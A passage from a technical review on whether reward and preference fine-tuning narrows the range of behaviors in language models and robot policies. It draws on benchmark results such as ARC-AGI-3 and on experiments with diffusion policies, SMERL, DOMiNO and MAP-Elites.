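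The closest evidence comes from *best-of-16* sampling, which Kirk and colleagues compared with SFT and RLHF. This method leaves the SFT model unchanged, draws 16 outputs from it and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It beat RLHF at summarizing both Reddit posts and news, so the SFT model could already write better summaries than the RLHF model usually did, as long as something selected them. The reward model could still select them on news, where its agreement with human preferences was 71.6%, only slightly below the 75.8% on Reddit summaries.

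This supports keeping a model with varied outputs when a reliable selector is available and there is enough compute to generate several outputs. It doesn't show that RLHF removed the model's ability to write the better summaries, because the RLHF model had one attempt and the SFT model had sixteen. Giving both models sixteen attempts and the same selector would be a fairer test. On the instruction tasks, a single attempt by the RLHF model beat best-of-16 sampling.

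Both studies also cover few kinds of change. Karouzos and colleagues tested only one direction for each pair of domains, so they don't know whether a model trained on news would transfer equally well to Reddit. All their texts were in English, and their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles changes the subject and tone, but the approach that works on one mostly works on the other, so this shift does little to test whether a model can behave differently when new conditions require it.

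### Commercial models in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, is a harder test of adaptation. It puts a model in turn-based games on a grid of colored cells, without telling it the rules or the goal. The model has to act, watch what changes and work out what counts as success. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

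Two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at first scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, which covers an analysis of 160 games they played. GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the best verified score to 7.78% by July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In results released in December, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on that setup with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

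All of these are commercial models that went through extensive post-training. That training may have removed some behaviors, but the later models still learned to play games without being given the rules. This rules out the strongest form of the worry, that heavy post-training leaves a model unable to adapt to unfamiliar situations.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case because d'Aliberti and colleagues found its range of solutions so narrow, yet its low score on ARC-AGI-3 was largely due to its setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could retain its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened,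 and use it to plan. They also reran the games that went badly and kept the better result. This raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing its weights.

GPT-6.2 Astra likewise went from 70.3% to 100% when a different setup let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. These gains are consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the corridor robot needs no random variation if it can remember which routes have failed. A model that gives the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated may still change its behavior when each prompt includes the results of its last move. The games suit this adaptation because a wrong guess usually uses up a few actions and the model can try again.

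The scores can't measure how much preference training helped or hurt performance. The models that scored below 1% had also gone through post-training, and the later models differ from them in many ways besides their preference data. None of the results includes a matched base model. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5's score from a "30% model baseline" to 100% with its own agent system, but that baseline is the finished commercial model, not the version before post-training.

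A raw base model might also fail for an uninteresting reason, such as not giving its moves in the required format. A better test would take a model that had learned the format through SFT, preference-train one copy, and run both copies in the same games with the same memory and number of actions. Some games should penalize the strategy that preference training favored, so that a copy with no other strategy would clearly fail.

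## Experiments on robot policies fine-tuned with rewards

Robots allow a cleaner test than language models because researchers can count a robot's modes, or ways of doing a task. A program can sort each run by the route the robot took and record whether the run succeeded. The results show how many modes a policy still uses and how many of them work, two quantities that measures of text variety cannot easily separate. In simulation, researchers can also run a policy a thousand times or block a route with little effort.

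The rewards in these experiments come from the task, such as reaching a goal or placing an object, not from people's judgments, so the training resembles RLVR more than RLHF.

### How a diffusion policy chooses an action

Many of these robots use a *diffusion policy*, in which a neural network starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in several steps until they form a short sequence of movements. The network also receives the robot's current state, so the movements depend on both that state and the starting numbers. During training, researchers add noise to demonstrated movements and the network learns to predict the added noise.

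Such a policy should be able to represent several modes. The corridor robot would take the left or right route around the crate depending on the starting noise. A simpler policy that learned the average of the demonstrations would drive straight into the crate.

Longhini and colleagues compared three ways of tuning a diffusion policy with rewards:

- Direct fine-tuning changes the network's weights. It treats each noise-removal step as a decision that reinforcement learning can improve.
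- Residual tuning freezes the network and trains a second, smaller one that adds a limited correction to each movement.
- Steering also freezes the network, but trains a second one to choose the starting noise.

Residual tuning and steering add a second network and leave the original policy intact. If the tuned robot stops taking the right-hand route, its developers can restore the original policy by switching off the second network. These methods can therefore only suppress a route, whereas direct fine-tuning can erase it from the policy. Developers can still recover the route if they kept a copy of the old weights.

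### Twenty routes reduced to a few

The main experiments used a simulated arm on three tasks. In Reach, the arm goes around either side of an obstacle and then touches a ball. In Lift, it grips a peg from either of two sides and stands it upright. In Avoid, it crosses a table of fixed obstacles by any of 24 routes. For each task, the researchers trained a policy to imitate 1,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program and then tuned it with rewards.

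They tested every policy on 1,024 runs and counted a mode as solved if the policy succeeded on at least 80% of its runs in that mode. The table gives the success rate and the number of solved modes, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Reach (2 modes) | Lift (2 modes) | Avoid (24 modes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 32%, 0 solved | 14%, 0 solved | 94%, 20 solved |
| Direct | 93%, 2 solved | 99%, 1 solved | 100%, 6.3 solved |
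| Direct, with more noise-removal steps | 99%, 2 solved | 100%, 1 solved | 100%, 1 solved |
| Residual | 100%, 2 solved | 100%, 1 solved | 98%, 1 solved |
| Steering | 98%, 2 solved | 78%, 0.7 solved | 100%, 2 solved |

On the Avoid task, reward training removed routes that worked. The imitation policy already succeeded 94% of the time and could complete the task by 20 different routes. The tuned policies raised the success rate by at most six percentage points, but completed the task by only one to about six routes. They almost never failed, so they must rarely have tried the others. Longhini and colleagues think this probably happened because the routes differ in length, which biases training toward the shorter ones.

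The policy's input on Avoid contains only the hand's actual and intended positions. It could not detect a new obstacle on the route it uses most, so random variation in its route could help. Suppose the imitation policy takes that route on a tenth of its runs (an invented figure). With the route blocked, the imitation policy would still succeed about 85% of the time, while a policy with no other route would always fail. The imitation policy would then succeed more often overall if the obstacle were present on more than about one run in fifteen.

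On Reach, the imitation policy approached the ball from both sides but usually failed. Tuning kept both approaches and made them reliable. On Lift, the imitation policy also tried both sides, but it succeeded only 14% of the time. After direct or residual tuning, the policy almost always succeeded from one side and almost never tried the other. This reduced variety, but the abandoned behavior was a poor fallback because it rarely worked. Switching back to the original policy would help much more on Avoid than on Lift.

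In a simpler experiment, a point moved across a plane toward any of four goals. The researchers trained a policy on demonstrations that reached all four, then rotated the goals and tuned the policy with rewards. After a rotation of 22.5 degrees, the policy still solved all four goals with residual tuning, but only 2.3 on average with direct tuning. After 45 degrees, it solved 2 with residual tuning and 1.7 with direct tuning. Both methods therefore lost more of the demonstrated behaviors when the rewarded goals were farther from the original ones.

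Reward training can also give a policy a new ability while narrowing its behavior. In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to complete three of four jobs, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle, in any order. The imitation policy completed one or two jobs in several different combinations but never three. Residual tuning and steering raised the success rate to at least 99%, but the robot always did the same three jobs in the same order.

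### A bonus for distinguishable behavior

Longhini and colleagues tried to prevent this narrowing with a bonus based on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. At the start of each run, the policy receives a random code, such as a number from 1 to 4, and keeps it until the run ends. Fresh noise arrives every few movements, so a fixed code helps the robot follow one route from start to finish. A separate classifier looks at the states the robot visits and tries to guess the code. The easier the code is to guess, the larger the bonus:

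bonus = λ·( log q(z | s) − log p(z) )

Here z is the code, s is the state, p(z) is the probability of choosing that code, and q(z | s) is the probability the classifier assigns to that code given the state. The constant λ sets the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward. With four equally likely codes, the bonus is zero if the classifier gives each code a probability of one quarter. If it gives the correct code a probability of 1, the bonus is λ·log 4, or about 1.39λ. The policy can earn this bonus only by behaving differently for different codes.

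Training uses only the bonus at first, so that the codes become associated with different behaviors before the task reward is added and can favor one of them. To check that the bonus tracks the number of modes, the researchers trained policies on demonstrations with one, two and four goals. The bracketed quantity averaged 0, 0.58 and 1.06, compared with ideal values of 0, 0.69 and 1.39.

The bonus preserved some of the modes. On Avoid, the policies tuned with the bonus solved between 7.3 and 10 routes, up from one to about six without it, and still succeeded on 94–100% of runs. Steering improved most, from 2 routes to 10 with no loss of success, but the imitation policy had solved 20. On Lift, residual tuning with the bonus solved both sides, while direct tuning still solved only one.

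General bonuses for exploration were less effective than the mutual-information bonus. When a simulated four-legged robot could walk to any of four goals, steering led it to the same goal every time, even with an added entropy or novelty bonus. With the mutual-information bonus, it reliably reached 3.7 of the four goals on average, and its overall success rate was 97% instead of 100%.

Steering with the bonus lowered the success rate more in the kitchen, from 99% to 82%, but it found an average of 2.3 reliable sequences instead of one. A larger λ also lowered success on Lift, so developers have to choose how much performance to give up for variety.

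The bonus rewards behaviors that a classifier can tell apart, but these may not be the behaviors a robot will need. Two slightly different paths on the same side of an obstacle can earn the bonus, and the researchers sometimes found that two codes produced the same mode. A better bonus would have to distinguish routes that one obstacle could block at the same time from routes that would fail separately.

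### Training with a disabled joint

Longhini and colleagues also disabled the first joint of one of the four-legged robot's legs. With the joint disabled, the robot reached a goal on only 5% of runs before tuning. After ordinary steering, it reached a goal on 98% of runs, but always the same one. With the mutual-information bonus, it attempted all four goals about equally often but succeeded on only 69% of runs.

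The researchers trained both steering policies with the joint already disabled, so both could learn to walk on the damaged leg. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether variety helps a robot cope with new damage. To test the value of an existing fallback, they would have needed to train the robots with all joints working and disable the joint only afterwards.

The single-mode policy also did better because reaching any goal counted as success. The varied policy's success rates for the four goals were 2%, 92%, 79% and 98%, and it kept attempting the goal it almost never reached. If someone had always given it the code for its best goal, it would have matched the single-mode policy's 98%. A robot that keeps several behaviors needs a way to choose among them when some no longer work.

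### Imitation can lose a mode before reward training starts

These comparisons assume that the imitation policy has several modes that fine-tuning could remove. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* challenges that assumption with results from diffusion policies trained only on demonstrations. In its Push-T task, a robot turns a T-shaped block 180 degrees, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The researchers paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch, so neither direction had an advantage.

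Ten policies, trained with different random seeds, were run 50 times each. Eight of them used only one direction, and on average a policy took its most common direction in 97.6% of runs. The most common direction varied from seed to seed, so the imbalance was not caused by a hidden advantage of one direction.

The researchers also calculated an ideal noise-removal rule directly from the demonstrations. It produced both directions about equally often, so diffusion itself does not make a collapse inevitable. Given the same 256 samples of starting noise, the ideal rule led to 174 different demonstrated movement sequences, while the trained policies led to 2.6 on average.

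Their explanation starts with how training pairs each demonstrated movement with a random noise sample. Under heavy noise, the clockwise and counterclockwise movements look alike, so the best prediction is close to their average. As the noise clears, the network has to separate the two directions again. If it has learned to do this only weakly, a small chance variation in training can make nearly every run go in the same direction.

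The remedy rearranges the noise samples within each batch to minimize the total distance between movements and their paired samples. Clockwise and counterclockwise movements then tend to be paired with different regions of the noise, without anyone having to label the directions. On Push-T, the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35% of runs, while the task score stayed at about 95%.

Ordinary training became more one-sided as it went on, and the remedy worked better when the researchers introduced it earlier. The policy ended up taking the more common direction in 65% of runs when they introduced the remedy at epoch 50, and in 77% when they introduced it at epoch 100. A developer who wants to keep both directions may therefore need to act during imitation training, well before any reward training.

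Some of the restored behaviors were unreliable. In each of two tasks with four modes, ordinary training had eliminated one mode. The remedy restored it in both, with success rates of 86% for placing a shoe and 40% for rotating an object with a QR code. The reported uncertainties correspond to only seven and five runs, so both rates are very rough. In two tasks with a real humanoid robot, the remedy made the robot use both arms equally often instead of always the same one, but success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other. Each policy had at most 20 runs, too few to tell whether these falls were due to chance.

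The results do not mean that imitation always leaves one mode, because Longhini and colleagues found that their imitation policies for Reach and Lift used both modes almost equally. The Push-T runs also began from a configuration in which both directions were equally good, whereas the peg's starting position varied on Lift. A Lift policy could therefore always make the same choice from any one position and still use both sides across the whole test. Variety across starting positions is evidence that a policy has a varied repertoire, but not that it varies its choice from the same position.

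Similarly, a Push-T policy that always turns the block clockwise from 180 degrees might turn it counterclockwise if that way were clearly shorter. The researchers did not test this or block either direction. Their experiments show that a policy can favor one behavior even when its demonstrations are balanced. Researchers who measure only the finished policy can therefore mistakenly attribute a narrowing that happened during imitation to reward training.

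### Reward training can teach recovery

In other robot experiments, reward training made policies better at handling new conditions. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied OpenVLA, an open *vision-language-action model* (VLA) with a language component of 7 billion parameters. A VLA takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Here, the model controlled a simulated arm that picked up objects and placed them on a plate.

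One version of the policy trained by SFT on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, and more demonstrations did not improve it noticeably. The other started with only 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO, earning a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it correctly.

On a test that combined unseen objects and tables, the reward-trained model did 42.6% better than the SFT model. The researchers then tested each kind of change separately. The table gives the success rates for some of those tests.

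| Condition | SFT | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78% | 94% |
| Unseen table | 72% | 84% |
| Strong image disturbance | 51% | 67% |
| Unseen objects | 45% | 71% |
| New instruction wording | 67% | 89% |
| New robot starting pose | 34% | 80% |
| Object moved during the run | 29% | 75% |

The reward-trained model also did better in training conditions, so part of this advantage is general competence. Under strong image disturbance, the SFT model kept 65% of its success rate in training conditions and the reward-trained model kept 71%. When the object moved during the run, the SFT model kept 37% and the reward-trained model kept 79%. Reward training therefore helped much more with unexpected physical situations than with unfamiliar images.

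The recorded runs suggest why. After a failed grasp, the SFT model carried on as if it were holding the object. The reward-trained model tried again, and it also adjusted when the object moved. Liu and colleagues say such cases probably never appear in the motion planner's demonstrations, which follow efficient paths. During reward training, the arm covered a wider area and held its gripper at more angles than in the demonstrations.

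A robot makes mistakes as it practices, and after a mistake it gets a reward only if it recovers. It can therefore learn fallback behaviors that its demonstrators never showed. The corridor robot could likewise learn to go right if its training sometimes included a cart on the left.

Differences in how much the training conditions varied may explain why reward training removed alternative routes on Avoid but taught recovery in the pick-and-place task. The obstacles on Avoid never moved, so the shortest route always worked and the robot gained nothing by practicing the others. In the pick-and-place training, positions varied and grasps sometimes failed, so recovering earned rewards. However, the two studies differ in many other ways, and nobody varied this factor alone.

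Liu and colleagues did not count modes or measure how much the model's behavior varied from an identical start. Their model may have learned to recover from a bad grasp while losing one of its ways of making a good one. They also compared two trained models instead of testing the same model before and after reward training, so their results can't show whether reward training removed a behavior the model had before.

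### The same models before and after reward training

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make that before-and-after comparison in *π_RL*, using π0 and π0.5, two VLAs that generate movements by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. They first trained each model on demonstrations, then used PPO to tune only the part that produces movements, leaving the vision and language parts unchanged.

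On a similar pick-and-place benchmark, they used two versions of their method. With the better version for each model, average success in new conditions rose from 18.1% to 39.3% for π0 and from 26.4% to 53.4% for π0.5. With that same version, π0.5's success in training conditions rose from 40.1% to 89.7%, so its generalization gap grew from about 14 points to 36 even though its success in new conditions doubled. DPO on news summaries also widened the gap while improving the score.

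Reward training can teach a model to recover but does not guarantee it, and π0.5 improved more than π0. In a test where the object changed position, π0.5's success rate rose from 13.5% to 54.7% with one version of the method and to 36.2% with the other. With the same two versions, π0's success rate rose from 9.6% to 10.9% and 17.4%. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that π0 overfits more because it also receives the robot's joint positions as input.

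The effect of reward training also depended on the type of change. Gains carried over to new environments in CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot completes several small jobs in a row. On MetaWorld tasks absent from training, results fluctuated without a significant improvement. The researchers conclude that reward training mainly refined the robots' movements and did not give them a broader ability to do new tasks. As in the language-model tests, some results could get worse even when the average rose.

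None of this reward training used human preferences. Liu and colleagues tried a form of DPO, but they derived its pairs of better and worse runs from the task reward. PPO outperformed it, and they tested only PPO in new conditions. Training on human preferences could also suppress a route that works but looks awkward to the people watching, whereas a reward for success would not penalize that route.

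### Blocking a route only after training

Li, Krohn and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient*, studied a situation closer to the parked-cart problem. They trained a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant to walk through mazes, and added random obstacles only when testing it. The obstacles blocked some of the paths the robot could have learned.

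Their policy had learned several paths and could follow a particular one on request. A simple planner selected a path for the Ant robot and switched to another if the robot stayed in one place for ten steps. With this planner, the robot reached the goal in all 20 test runs, taking 162 steps on average.

Six other learning algorithms succeeded on at most half of their runs. The two best, TD3 and DIPO, each reached 50%, although they had succeeded on at least 98% of runs in three of the four mazes without added obstacles. Their robots usually got stuck in front of an obstacle until time ran out. These algorithms had each learned only one path in the original mazes, which would explain why they failed about half the time when random obstacles were added.

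This is good evidence that a fallback can help after an unexpected change. The robot also needed little randomness because the planner could detect a failure. But only the varied policy had a planner, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of knowing several paths from that of noticing that one has failed. A planner would not have helped a robot that knew only one path, and a robot that knew several might have stayed stuck without a planner.

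The experiment also does not show what fine-tuning removes. Li and colleagues trained their agents from scratch to find and keep several solutions, so there was no imitation policy whose modes fine-tuning could remove. They compared a method designed to preserve variety with methods that were not, so differences in how well the methods learned could also have affected the result.

Keeping several paths made the robot slower when nothing blocked its way. In the two mazes with the most paths, the varied policy took about 70% more steps on average than TD3, mainly because it sometimes chose a longer path. Li and colleagues note that developers can avoid much of this slowdown by estimating the return from each path and choosing the best one. The robot could then take the fastest path by default and keep the slower ones for when it gets stuck.

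## Experiments on agents trained to hold several solutions

The Ant maze experiment could not isolate the benefit of knowing several paths. Other researchers have come closer by deliberately training agents to hold several solutions, changing the environment, and comparing these agents with ones that lack that variety.

In most of these experiments, researchers train a set of behaviors in one environment, then damage the robot, change the friction or add an obstacle. Without being told what has changed, the agent tries several behaviors from its set and keeps the one that scores best. Unlike the robot in the earlier retry formula, which picks a route at random each time and may repeat a failure, this agent can try different behaviors without repeating any.

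### A map of 13,000 gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used this approach on a real six-legged robot. Its gait depends on 36 numbers that set the timing and size of each leg's movements. The researchers described each gait by the proportion of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. They rounded each proportion to one of five values, which gives 15,625 possible types of gait.

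An algorithm called MAP-Elites searches for the fastest gait of each type. It first simulates 400 random gaits and files each under its type. It then repeatedly picks a stored gait at random, changes some of its numbers and simulates the result. The algorithm adds the new gait to the map if the map has no gait of that type or only a slower one. A slow gait therefore stays in the map unless the algorithm finds a faster one of the same type. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

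The map contains gaits that barely use a particular leg. Some of these still work when that leg is missing, even though the simulated robot was never damaged.

When the real robot slows down, it searches the map for a faster gait. A statistical model starts from the simulated speeds and gives every gait a predicted speed μ and an uncertainty σ. The robot tries the gait with the highest value of μ + 0.05σ, measures its actual speed, and corrects the predictions for that gait and similar ones. One trial that is slower than predicted can lower the predictions for a whole family of gaits. The search stops when the best gait tried so far reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

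The researchers tested the robot with one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg removed, or two legs removed. Across these four kinds of damage, it took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds to find a new gait. It then walked at a median speed of between 0.17 and 0.24 meters per second, while a standard hand-designed gait reached only 0.03 to 0.05. Even the undamaged robot needed a median of three trials, so some of the searching makes up for errors in the simulator.

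To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cully and colleagues removed them one at a time in simulations with each of the six legs missing in turn. The table gives the median speed, in meters per second, of the best gait found.

| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Map, gaits tried at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Map, same search without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
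| Map, local search | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No map, model-based search | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No map, local search | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The map mattered more than any other part of the method. A robot that tried 17 gaits from its map at random reached about 80% of the full method's speed, while robots without a map hardly moved.

However, the map gives a robot gaits that are good as well as varied. The robots without a map had to learn to walk from nothing, on a damaged body, in 17 or 150 trials. No comparison robot started with one fast gait to adjust, or with thousands of fast gaits that were all alike. The experiment shows that a store of good and varied gaits is very useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from the variety.

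### Rewarding variety only when performance is good

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained varied policies with reinforcement learning. Their method, SMERL, uses the kind of bonus that Longhini and colleagues later used in fine-tuning, which a policy earns when a classifier can guess its random code. SMERL pays the bonus only when the run is nearly as good as the best known policy:

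reward = r + α·b if R ≥ R* − ε, and r otherwise

Here r is the task reward, b is the bonus and α is its weight. R is the total reward for the run, R* is the total that an ordinarily trained agent achieves, and ε is the tolerance, which was 10% of R* in the main experiments. A policy therefore receives the bonus for doing the task differently only if it also does the task well.

The tolerance determines which fallback routes the robot is encouraged to keep. Suppose the corridor robot's routes A, B and C score 1, 0.8 and 0.5. With a 10% tolerance, only runs scoring at least 0.9 earn the bonus, so SMERL gives no bonus for keeping B, even though the robot needs B when a cart blocks A. A 20% tolerance would protect B but not C.

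Kumar and colleagues state this limit formally. They expect SMERL to cope with a new environment if the best policy there would also have been nearly optimal in training and would behave the same way in both environments. Their proof that SMERL finds the right set of policies also requires at least as many codes as there are nearly optimal deterministic policies. The walking experiments used only five codes, so the proof doesn't guarantee those results.

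The researchers trained three simulated robots (a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a running "half-cheetah"), then added an obstacle, briefly pushed a joint, or switched off some motors. They tried each of the five policies once, then ran the best one five more times to score it. SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary training in all nine combinations of robot and disturbance, whether ordinary training produced one policy or five. Adding the bonus regardless of performance gave less consistent results. Under the largest disturbances, every method failed on most tests.

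The table compares the policy that scored best without a push to the best of all five policies at each push strength. These scores come from a single training run and show when the alternatives helped.

| Robot and push | Best policy before the push | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, none | 664 | 664 |
| Hopper, 50 | 668 | 668 |
| Hopper, 70 | 376 | 630 |
| Hopper, 90 | 191 | 635 |
| Walker, none | 894 | 894 |
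| Walker, 50 | 788 | 788 |
| Walker, 70 | 475 | 514 |
| Walker, 90 | 35 | 122 |

Under mild pushes, the policy that was originally best stayed best, so having the other four didn't help. When the pushes reached 90, the hopper's original best policy lost most of its score, while another lost almost none. None of the walker's policies held up that well, and the best scored only 122. When the half-cheetah faced obstacles instead of pushes, the same policy was best at every height, so switching would not have helped.

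### Ten policies with and without a reward for variety

An agent with five policies has an advantage over an agent with one, even if the five weren't trained to differ, because chance differences in training may leave one of them better suited to the new conditions. In the SMERL experiments, five ordinarily trained policies did better than one in eight of the nine combinations. A fair test of whether variety helps must therefore compare agents with the same number of policies.

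Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, included such a control. Their method, DOMiNO, trains ten policies at once. The first pursues only the task reward. Each of the others tries to behave differently from its nearest neighbor in the set while keeping at least 90% of the first one's score. To measure the difference, the researchers record the robot's joint positions and velocities, φ, and average them over each policy's runs to get ψ. Policy i then earns a diversity reward of

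φ · (ψ_i − ψ_nearest)

which is high when the robot's current posture and movement are more typical of policy i than of its nearest neighbor. If a policy falls below 90% of the first one's score, training shifts weight from this reward to the task reward, and it shifts the weight back when the policy recovers. Given only a reward for standing, a simulated two-legged robot learned to stand on both legs, balance on either one, spread its legs and stamp.

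Zahavy and colleagues then disturbed the robot in five ways, including repeated motor failures. They ran each of the ten policies ten times, chose the best, and scored it on 40 further runs. Under small disturbances, DOMiNO matched a single policy trained only on the task, and under large ones it scored 1.5 to 2 times as high. Every method's score fell as the disturbances grew, so a doubled score could still be poor.

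The control was ten policies trained without a diversity reward. They did about as well as the single policy, and the researchers concluded that training had found the same policy ten times. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from the variety of the policies, not their number. This is the strongest evidence of its kind because the sets compared were the same size, trained on the same task, and given the same number of trials.

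DOMiNO helped less with a different two-legged robot on rough ground. Variety helped somewhat when the researchers added stumps or pits, but performance still dropped a lot. Variety did no harm when they added stairs.

An agent also needs the right amount of variety, and developers may not know in advance how much that is. Zahavy and colleagues tested SMERL's rule with their own diversity bonus. They chose a weight of 0.5 for the bonus based only on variety and undisturbed performance, but a weight of 1 worked better under disturbance, about as well as DOMiNO. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing SMERL's settings on one of the obstacle tests, which a developer can do only after guessing what kind of change is coming.

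### Large sets with few useful members

MAP-Elites needs someone to choose how to classify behaviors. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) automates that choice. It summarizes the states and actions that each policy produces, finds the few dimensions along which the better policies differ most, and organizes the map by them. It updates the dimensions as the search finds new policies.

They tested AutoQD on a simulated two-legged robot by changing the ground's friction or the robot's mass. The table compares AutoQD with five other methods. Aurora and LSTM-Aurora also learn how to classify behaviors, RegularQD classifies them by how often each foot touches the ground, and DvD-ES evolves ten policies together for performance and variety. "Effective behaviors" is the Vendi score described earlier. The last two columns add up the performance of each method's best policy over a range of changes.

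| Method | Effective behaviors | Average score before change | Best score before change | Friction total | Mass total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 12.2 | −33 | 239 | 1,430 | 296 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 3.4 | −9 | 251 | 1,226 | 272 |
| Aurora | 2.9 | −48 | 254 | 1,309 | 261 |
| DvD-ES | 1.1 | 182 | 196 | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 5.5 | −51 | 191 | 496 | 71 |
| RegularQD | 1.6 | 2 | 7 | 30 | 13 |

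AutoQD had the most variety and the highest totals, but its average policy walked badly even before the conditions changed. Afterward, many of its policies failed and a few did very well. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis consider this normal for a varied set, which they think needs only some members that adapt much better than the rest. But the totals describe the best policy in the set and don't measure how many trials a robot would need to find it among the poor ones.

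Methods that produced more variety were not always more robust. DvD-ES learned essentially one gait, yet its friction total was 84% of AutoQD's and more than twice SMERL's. One good gait can apparently tolerate a wide range of friction. DvD-ES did less well when mass changed, with a total that was 38% of AutoQD's. The methods also differ in how they train and in how good their best policies are, so the table can't isolate the effect of variety as DOMiNO's control does.

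### What the benefit depends on

A robot has to detect a problem before it can search for an alternative behavior. The six-legged robot measures its speed with a camera and starts searching when the speed drops by an amount set by its user. In the SMERL and DOMiNO experiments, the researchers started the trials, so the agents did not have to detect a problem. The agents also received an accurate score after each trial. Without a way to measure its success after a change, a robot has no basis for choosing among its behaviors.

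The change must also last or recur for the search to be worthwhile. A missing leg is permanent. The pushes in the SMERL tests were brief, but they came at the same point in every run, so a policy that handled the push once would probably handle it again. Trying five policies would not help against a push that happens only once.

Trying out several policies can lower a robot's total score, and the SMERL results can be used to estimate by how much. With a push of 50, the walker's original policy scored 788 and was still the best of the five. Trying all five once would score a total of 2,029, compared with about 3,940 from five runs of the original, and the robot would end up with the policy it started with. If the low scores came from falls, a real robot might also have damaged itself. For the hopper at a push of 90, trying all five once would score more than five runs of the original, because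 the five average 522 and the original scores only 191. Ten runs of each policy, as in the DOMiNO tests, would be slow on a real robot, although Zahavy and colleagues found that about 30 runs in total were enough to beat the single policy.

Finally, the set has to contain a solution that works in the new condition. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, using 14 kinds of damage and 15 separately built maps. The arm reached the bin every time in 12 of the damage conditions. In the other two, it succeeded with only nine of the 15 maps in one condition and 12 in the other. According to the researchers, the movements needed after this damage were so different from the original ones that the map didn't include them.

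Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation* that undirected variety makes this kind of failure more likely. A four-legged robot needs different ways of walking to cope with new terrain, and a policy that rolls along the ground takes up a place in the set without helping. Their method lets the designer specify which parts of the body should move differently, such as the legs.

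Building a set of varied solutions requires a guess about which differences among them will matter. The guess did not have to be good for the six-legged robot, which recovered about as well when Cully and colleagues classified gaits by six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63. This may not hold in general, since the researchers blamed the arm's failures mainly on an overly simple classification, which recorded only where the hand ended up.

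### Deliberate and incidental variety

These experiments support keeping fallback behaviors, but the sets of behaviors they produce differ from the variety in a pretrained model. MAP-Elites, SMERL and DOMiNO all select behaviors for how well they perform and how much they differ from one another. A pretrained model's alternative behaviors reflect how often they appeared in its training data, and they include mistakes.

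Cully and colleagues measured how much the selection matters by filling the same kind of map with random gaits and keeping the fastest of each type. After 20 million trials, this map still had about 8,600 types of gait, but their average speed was 0.06 meters per second, compared with 0.22 for MAP-Elites. Most of these gaits would be useless as fallbacks. Imitation is a much better starting point than random gaits because demonstrators usually succeed, but Longhini and colleagues' imitation policies were reliable on only some tasks.

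The deliberately trained agents can also retrieve each behavior by its code or its place in the map. A pretrained policy usually has no such index. Developers can keep sampling from it, but a rare behavior will probably not appear within eight trials, the median number the six-legged robot needed.

Like the Ant experiment, these comparisons don't measure what fine-tuning removes. A direct test would take an imitation policy with several working modes, tune one copy until it uses only one mode, and block that mode for both the tuned and untuned copies. Both would get the same number of trials and the same method for choosing among their attempts. The untuned copy might still do worse, since reward training can also teach recovery.

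## Language-model training that preserves variety on purpose

If narrowing harms a model in new conditions, a training method that preserves more variety should do better there than one that preserves less, provided both do equally well on the training task. The comparison with DOMiNO's control group came close to this test for simulated robots, but few language-model studies have run it. Many report only that their outputs are more varied, or compare their method with a baseline that also did worse in training. A method can also score higher after 128 attempts without giving a better first answer, and most users see only the first answer.

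### Changing which policy is best

The KL penalty in ordinary preference training combines a cost for outputs that the base model rarely produces with a bonus for randomness. Both have the same weight, β. *Soft preference learning* (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the randomness bonus its own weight, α:

average reward + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref over the policy's outputs. The best policy becomes

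π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

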